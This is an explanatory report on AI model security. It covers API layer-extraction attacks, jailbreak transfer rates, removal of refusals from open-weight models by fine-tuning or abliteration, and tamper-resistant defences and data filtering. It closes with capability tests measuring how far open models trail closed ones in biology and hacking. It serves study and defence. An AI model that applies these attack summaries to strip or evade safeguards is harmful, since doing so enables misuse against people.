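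When a service hid the probabilities and returned only a category, the researchers could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs. Some of these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, so hiding the probabilities made limits on queries much more useful.

Large language models have far too many weights and too complicated a structure for this method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead recovered a single layer from some of OpenAI's models, using the last step of the calculation, in which the model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

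Before this step, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, **z**. It multiplies **z** by a fixed matrix, **W**, to get the list of scores, **s**, so **s = Wz**. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the hidden vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the list of scores has 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary.

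Suppose a model has five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The attacker can see only the scores in the last three columns.

| Token | Secret row of W | Prompt 1: secret z = (1, 2) | Prompt 2: secret z = (3, 1) | Prompt 3: secret z = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

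The scores for prompt 3 equal the scores for prompt 2 plus twice the scores for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Each column has five scores, but only two columns are independent, so the attacker learns that the hidden vector has two numbers.

The first two columns of scores also reveal the matrix **W**, up to a linear change. Together they equal **WG**, where **G** is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker cannot work out **G** from the scores, because a model with the matrix **WG** and correspondingly adjusted hidden vectors would give the same scores.

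Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which additional prompts added only noise. They first tested the method on six open models, and it gave the hidden size to within one for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 independent directions.

Commercial services did not return complete lists of scores, but OpenAI's reported probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list by combining these features over many queries. They tested five models with OpenAI's permission.

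| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for the gpt-3.5 models. To protect the weights, the researchers did not recover the matrices of the last three models, but estimated what recovering them would cost.

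The attack revealed an architectural detail that OpenAI had kept secret, but the one layer it recovered is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had. Distillation is a more practical way to imitate a large model, and some developers accuse competitors of doing it on a large scale.

OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, which removed some functions that customers had legitimate uses for. The attack cost about a tenth as much for someone who could both adjust scores and see probabilities, so one proposed remedy was to forbid using the two features together.

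### Attacks on current language models

Researchers usually test language models with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. To measure how much withholding weights helps, they would ideally attack the same model three times, using its weights, a proxy model, and queries alone. Outsiders can't do this for models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they don't have the weights, so the most direct recent comparison comes from open components.

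*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested images altered to make AI agents ignore price limits. The attack targeted image encoders, which turn images into numbers that a model can use. It succeeded 82% of the time on the encoder the researchers had prepared it for, and 39% to 52% of the time on three others. Lacking access to the exact encoder therefore lowered the success rate by 30 to 43 percentage points, though the paper describes the figures as rounded and only indicative.

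The same researchers attacked GPT-4o, a closed model, using different sets of open models as proxies. Attacks using a single proxy succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, and attacks using two together succeeded 41% of the time. Adding more models raised the rate only to 45%. An attacker with a poor proxy can apparently recover much of the lost success rate by adding a second one.

Attackers may not need a proxy at all. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compared several methods on two closed OpenAI models:

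| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG-T: transfers inputs prepared with gradients on other models | 31% | 0% |
| PAIR: revises inputs using the target's replies | 41% | 0% |
| TAP: searches several lines of revision | 43% | 0% |
| The paper's new transfer method, in its stronger version | 47% | 19% |

On GPT-4.1, an older proxy method did worse than two methods that only sent queries. The methods differ in more than access, and the new transfer method did best on both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so this result does not show that proxies are useless. OpenAI withheld the weights of both models, so withholding them cannot explain why GPT-5 was so much harder to attack. Better training or filtering seems a more likely explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how GPT-5 would have fared against an attacker with its weights.

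Researchers have put much of their effort into attacks that don't require model files. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreak methods. Six need full access to the target, three use a proxy together with queries, and 25 need only queries. The list covers published methods and does not show which ones criminals use.

Other recent papers show how much the success of proxies varies. *JailBound* (2026) and *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tested jailbreaks prepared on open models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) did the same with images. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested a less serious failure, in which a model misjudges whether a picture and a text match. Its figures below are for an existing method called SGA.

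| Paper | Success on closed models | Success on other open models |
|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% on Llama 3.1 8B, 44% on Gemma 3 |
| *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | 52% on Claude 4.5 Haiku, the most resistant target | 86% and 89% on two models |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | 16% to 30% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not compared here |
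| *On Success and Simplicity* | 69% on small GPT-4.1 models, 33% to 47% on small GPT-5 models | 65% to 91% on three models |

Differences in defences, size and training are more plausible explanations for the lower figures on closed models than the withholding of weights, because the attackers did not use the open models' weights either. They prepared their inputs elsewhere in both cases. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attributes the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude partly to size, estimating that these models are at least about ten times larger than the proxy.

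An attack's success can also depend heavily on the choice of proxy. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), jailbreaks developed on a 70-billion-parameter model worked 92% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 8% of the time on a 20-billion-parameter model. The paper still reports high success rates against closed frontier models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), however, describes transfer to proprietary models as unreliable. In one of its tests, the importance a model gave to the misleading part of an input fell from 63% to 35% after transfer, which may make the harmful request easier to recognise.

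Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different requests, numbers of attempts and ways of judging answers. Xu and colleagues criticise the field for relying on success rates without checking whether an attack works consistently. Published averages probably make proxy attacks look more reliable than they are, since researchers have more reason to publish a method that works than one that fails.

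Even a large reduction in the success rate may not protect the owner if attackers can keep trying. An attack that works 50% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and one that works 20% of the time still has an 89% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. But a malware author needs only one file to get through, so withholding the weights helps most when the owner also limits attempts and notices the failed ones.

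## Experiments: removing and hardening safeguards in downloadable models

If someone can download a language model's weights and remove its refusals, he can misuse the model without having to trick it. Researchers have measured what this costs and have tried to build safeguards that resist removal. A developer with such safeguards would have much less reason to keep its weights private.

So far, attackers are well ahead of defenders. The most durable defence seems to be keeping dangerous text out of the training data. This works for some subjects but fails when an attacker can supply the missing knowledge.

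### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but removes little of that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 described such later training as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

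A model's refusals and knowledge are encoded in the same weights, and the developer cannot lock any of those weights. Anyone who has the file can fine-tune the model on examples in which harmful requests get answers. Each training step shifts the weights slightly, making answers more likely and refusals less likely. Training a model to stop refusing chemistry questions takes very little text, far less than teaching it chemistry. Another method, often called abliteration, suppresses the internal pattern that leads to a refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that newer models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 do not uniformly resist abliteration better than their predecessors.

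In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The BadLlama study, also from 2023, removed the refusals of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and the researchers altered it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore faces some of the same risk as one that releases its weights, but it can screen customers' data, log the training and withdraw the resulting model. Meta could do none of this once people had downloaded Llama 2. Screening is imperfect because customers can hide a small share of harmful examples among ordinary ones, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*.

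### How recent models fare

Hossain and colleagues also ran one of the broadest recent tests, trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened. A program scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing it was. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

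Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of deliberately harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, between 0.76 and 0.84. Some models rarely refused even before tampering. The chat version of Mistral 7B, for example, started at 0.64.

Larger models were no safer. With only 64 harmful examples, the researchers brought the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same kind of attack. They did not test the largest open-weight models, whose cost may deter some attackers. But these results give no reason to think that size makes the refusals themselves stronger.

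People can also remove safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harmfulness scores, with little loss of ability. A business that adapts a public model to its own documents may therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

These scores measure whether a model has stopped refusing, not whether its answers would help anyone cause harm. An answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. The limit excludes models this badly damaged, but even a model that keeps its general abilities may provide no dangerous information beyond what is available in a library.

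How much an attacker gains by removing a model's refusals depends on the model's underlying abilities. Tse and colleagues, drawing on *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), say that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Developers could measure this gap before releasing a model, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers did so rigorously. In their paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

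### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can try to make a model resist tampering by attacking it during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, in a way that an attacker could easily reverse. They then repeatedly simulated a short fine-tuning attack, checked how much of the knowledge it had recovered, and adjusted the weights from before the attack to make the same attack less successful.

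If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the method looks for weights that

**minimise a × average of D(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)**

D measures how far the defence has failed after an attack, and R measures the damage to ordinary abilities. The numbers a and b set the balance between D and R. For biology the researchers used a = 4 and b = 1, so resistance to tampering counted heavily.

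The choice of D mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding the model for uncertainty than for large errors on dangerous text. Rewarding uncertainty kept the model's predictions about dangerous text close to guesswork throughout the simulated attack. Rewarding large errors, an obvious choice, taught the model to make huge errors in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered.

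They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most of these were 500 steps long, while the simulated attacks in training had lasted only 64. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert topics related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%.

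| Subject | Original model | TAR model before attacks | TAR model after attacks, on average | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

An older method, RMU, looked nearly as good at first, with a biology score of 31.2%, but after the attacks its score rose back to 64.9%. TAR was a clear improvement, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points.

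TAR worked less well for refusals. After five kinds of tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary Llama 3. Its conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the protection varied with the attacker's fine-tuning method and was less reliable at some training speeds they had not simulated. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works. The averages in the table therefore overstate how well the defence would work against a persistent attacker.

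### What outside testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues soon questioned such claims, re-examining several defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and a 2025 test by Che and colleagues both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less able at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments for these reasons and because it takes a lot of computing power.

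Casper and colleagues say that those who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result from outside testers that Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since at 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples are only 625 steps. A larger part probably comes from the choice of attacks, because defenders tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when designing it.

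TamperBench supports this explanation. The TAR model its inventors published had a worst harmfulness score 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama 3. But it scored only about 18% on the test of general knowledge, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. TamperBench did not repeat the original experiment, because it tests refusals, whereas TAR had its best results in suppressing knowledge.

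Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences to three models. No defence reliably withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The team then tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful.

| Defence and model | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence | Strong attack, tuned defence |
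|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or higher |
| Booster on Llama 3 8B, before chat training | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or higher |
| A version of TAR on Llama 3 8B, after chat training | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or higher |

The weak attack resembles what a customer might get past a company that screens fine-tuning data and limits training length. Anyone who has downloaded the weights faces neither restriction. These defences may therefore be more useful to a company that withholds its weights and sells fine-tuning than to one that publishes them, although most were also meant for open models.

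Unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget a subject, have a similar record. Tse and colleagues say that these methods tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning mostly recovers material a model has already learned, a developer might do better to keep that material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

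Their filter first checked each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed immediately. The simpler version of the filter discarded the rest. In the other version, the researchers used a small trained model in the last part of training to decide which flagged documents were a problem. This second check took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

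The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This later form of training scrambles the model's internal calculations when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking gave similar protection.

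The researchers fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this far better than those with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. On multiple-choice questions only, the filtered models did worse against one other kind of attack, which alters a model's internal calculations directly. The researchers suspected that this attack mainly taught the models to guess better.

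An attack of 10,000 steps is large compared with those in earlier studies, but still small. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. Its 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the 550 billion on which the model had originally trained. Filtering clearly makes a cheap attack less effective, but the experiment doesn't show how much a well-funded group would have to spend to teach the model what was filtered out.

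There are other reasons for caution. The unfiltered model had limited knowledge itself, because the researchers stopped training it once it scored 50% on the public biology questions in WMDP. Llama 3, a model of similar size, scored about 70% on the biology questions in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public questions, so the researchers used versions that are harder to game for their main results. The questions also cover only harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so a model that answers them well might still not help someone build a weapon. The team that built the defence also chose the attacks, as the inventors of TAR had done.

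### When the attacker supplies the information

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but only until the researchers fine-tuned the model. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

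O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That seems right when a single summary contains the answer, but less convincing for a long project in which a model might search for hundreds of papers, compare them and explain them to a beginner. However, Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers on the web more easily than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information on it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

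O'Brien and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by adding false documents about biological threats to its training data. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them to recognise the style of a correct answer.

### Filtering as an alternative to withholding

For published models, filtering has an advantage over refusals because the downloaded file contains less for an attacker to recover. But the developer has to choose filtering before training. If tests of a finished model reveal dangerous knowledge, the developer can withhold the weights that day, while filtering would require retraining the model from scratch.

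Filtering has had mixed results outside *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has done less to prevent toxic language or suppress narrow scientific topics, and it was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as hacking computers from defending them. A model that has never read about software flaws would be of little use to the people who fix them. Several leading developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explains precisely what it removes or how well this works.

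A company could also combine filtering with withholding by publishing a filtered model and offering the full version only as a service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which a company runs a filtered model and connects it to a database of sensitive information only for users it trusts. This uses the same weakness that lets attackers supply information themselves, but the company can control access only if it keeps the weights.

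### Unsolved problems

Nobody has shown that safeguards inside a downloadable model can seriously hinder a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal expensive. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how big.

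Most tests also cover only fine-tuning. An attacker could instead merge a model with another or remove some of its weights, and few researchers have tested defences against these methods. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the further problem of stopping a model from acquiring a chosen ability from new data after its release. The paper also notes that a safeguarded model's answers may help bring out harmful abilities in another model. If so, a company that keeps its weights private and enforces its refusals could still help an attacker improve an open model.

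*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards promising but early-stage, and adds that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. Withholding weights therefore does not make refusals reliable, though the developer can still fix them.

Some researchers are therefore looking for ways to withhold only part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe attempts, so far only in small models, to confine selected abilities to separate modules that the developer could leave out of the public version. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server while users run the rest. This slows the model, because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Developers could also publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current software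 can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the smallest model in TamperBench has about 600 million.

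## Capability tests: how much a public release would add

Attackers can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it can do without them and how much of that attackers can already get elsewhere. OpenAI tried to find out for one model by making the model as dangerous as the company could. Other organisations measure how far open models trail closed ones, and one team tested whether language models help novices in a laboratory. The results suggest that open models released up to mid-2025 added little to the most severe risks. There is much less evidence about the stronger models released since.

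### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model as a capable attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

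The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They taught the biology version to search the web and trained it on specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

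They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3, it would presumably be below that level too.

| Biology test | What it covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
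|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | About equal | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

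The fine-tuned model beat the expert score only on the long-answer test. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The extra training did little to improve hacking ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional challenges. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

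An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts as

**100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))**

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how far attempts fail for the same reasons. When α is 1, attempts are independent. If p is 10% and α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones and succeed 65% of the time. Their fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but it would probably alert the owner of a live system.

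### The disputed 1.2 points

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on the tacit knowledge test. In the original study, however, Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, although OpenAI's model card lists o3 as scoring higher. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, which may explain the discrepancy. Zhang may also have taken the figure from a chart.

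Either way, a gap of about one point is too small to show which model is better. The near tie also involved a version that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous and connected to the web, not the version people downloaded. On the study's other three biology tests, o3 was ahead, so Zhang's figure alone could give the false impression that the released model had nearly caught up with o3 in biology generally.

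The choice of expert score matters more. On the tacit knowledge test, the experts' most common answers together score 80%. A single expert who does better than four-fifths of the others scores 63%, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher than that.

### How much the test justified publication

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues call the added biological risk small but not zero. They probably overstate it, because they did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. But gpt-oss clearly outperformed those models on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online, so no model could have memorised the answers.

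The baseline also rose while OpenAI was deciding, because it first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when their makers released them. Gpt-oss looked less exceptional beside these newer models, and critics of marginal risk worry about this kind of rising baseline. Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

OpenAI had asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its methods. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted nine of those, but METR's table lists eight as adopted. The changes included training the model on more protocol errors and repeating a test whose earlier version had overestimated performance.

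The review was useful but narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. METR says it removed one passage at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share or justify them. This weakens the comparison with o3, which had already exceeded expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI misjudged whether o3 had reached High, it is not very reassuring that another model performs slightly worse than o3.

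METR also notes that the test did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then misuse. Wallace and colleagues also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. But halving some of the biology-related data had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

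### Measuring the lag

If open models soon match a withheld model, withholding it gains only a short delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It then calculates the lag as follows:

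1. For each day, find the open model with the highest score so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days since then, and average this number over the whole period.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch does the second step by recalculating all of them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is generous to open models. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months.

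For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and its lag would grow by a day every day until a better open model came out.

Measuring the lag only on release days therefore gives a smaller number. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an analysis on a personal website, measures it this way using a different index. It finds that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. At the time, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60.

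Epoch's estimate of the lag may be too low for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also do not always release their most capable ones, so the comparison may omit them. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

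Epoch's scores are also a partial check on OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss. The model scored 140.8, compared with 142.2 for DeepSeek R1 and 145.8 for the July 2025 version of Qwen3. The uncertainty is large, but these scores give no evidence that gpt-oss raised the general level of open models.

### The lag in hacking

The gap between open and closed models could be larger or smaller in a dangerous skill than in general scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

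AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and several longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. The longest attack that AISI describes has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released, so its lag there was longer than the headline range.

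AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking, so its result does not show how far open models trail in, for example, biology. The result also does not predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose advances were some of the largest AISI had seen.

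### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was an early opportunity to find out. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the main results:

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in exploiting flaws in Chrome | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
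| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open model yet on these tests, but it fell far short of the best American models. In the Chrome test, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running any code it chose on the target. It finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed model finished six or seven times. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given initial access.

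These scores do not directly show how many months Kimi K3 is behind closed models, because that would first require finding the older closed model it matches. CAISI's series since early 2025 shows Chinese models improving steadily at hacking but remaining behind American ones. The series compares models by nationality, so it is not quite a comparison of open and closed models.

A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of a closed model. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at general tasks because that model refused hacking requests. If so, its lag in general ability would be a poor guide to its lag in hacking.

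### From a lag on tests to a lag in harm

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have open equivalents. Criminals may be further behind than the tests suggest. Simulated networks lack active defenders, and AISI's simulations do not penalise a model for triggering alerts. A real attacker also has to get into the network, find worthwhile targets and make money from them. Criminal groups may take months to build a new model into their operations.

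A model's size also limits who can run it. The original gpt-oss-120b runs on one high-end graphics processor. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Most people couldn't run Kimi K3 on their own computers, but they could rent the necessary machines.

For some attackers, however, the lag may already be zero. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their filters turned off to measure their full abilities, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions. If those filters work well, a criminal may get more help from an open model that scores much lower on the tests. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without refusing, and AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

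Open models may also be cheaper to use. At their makers' advertised prices, one long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek's. The extra attempts help when the cheaper model succeeds occasionally and the attacker has many possible targets, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

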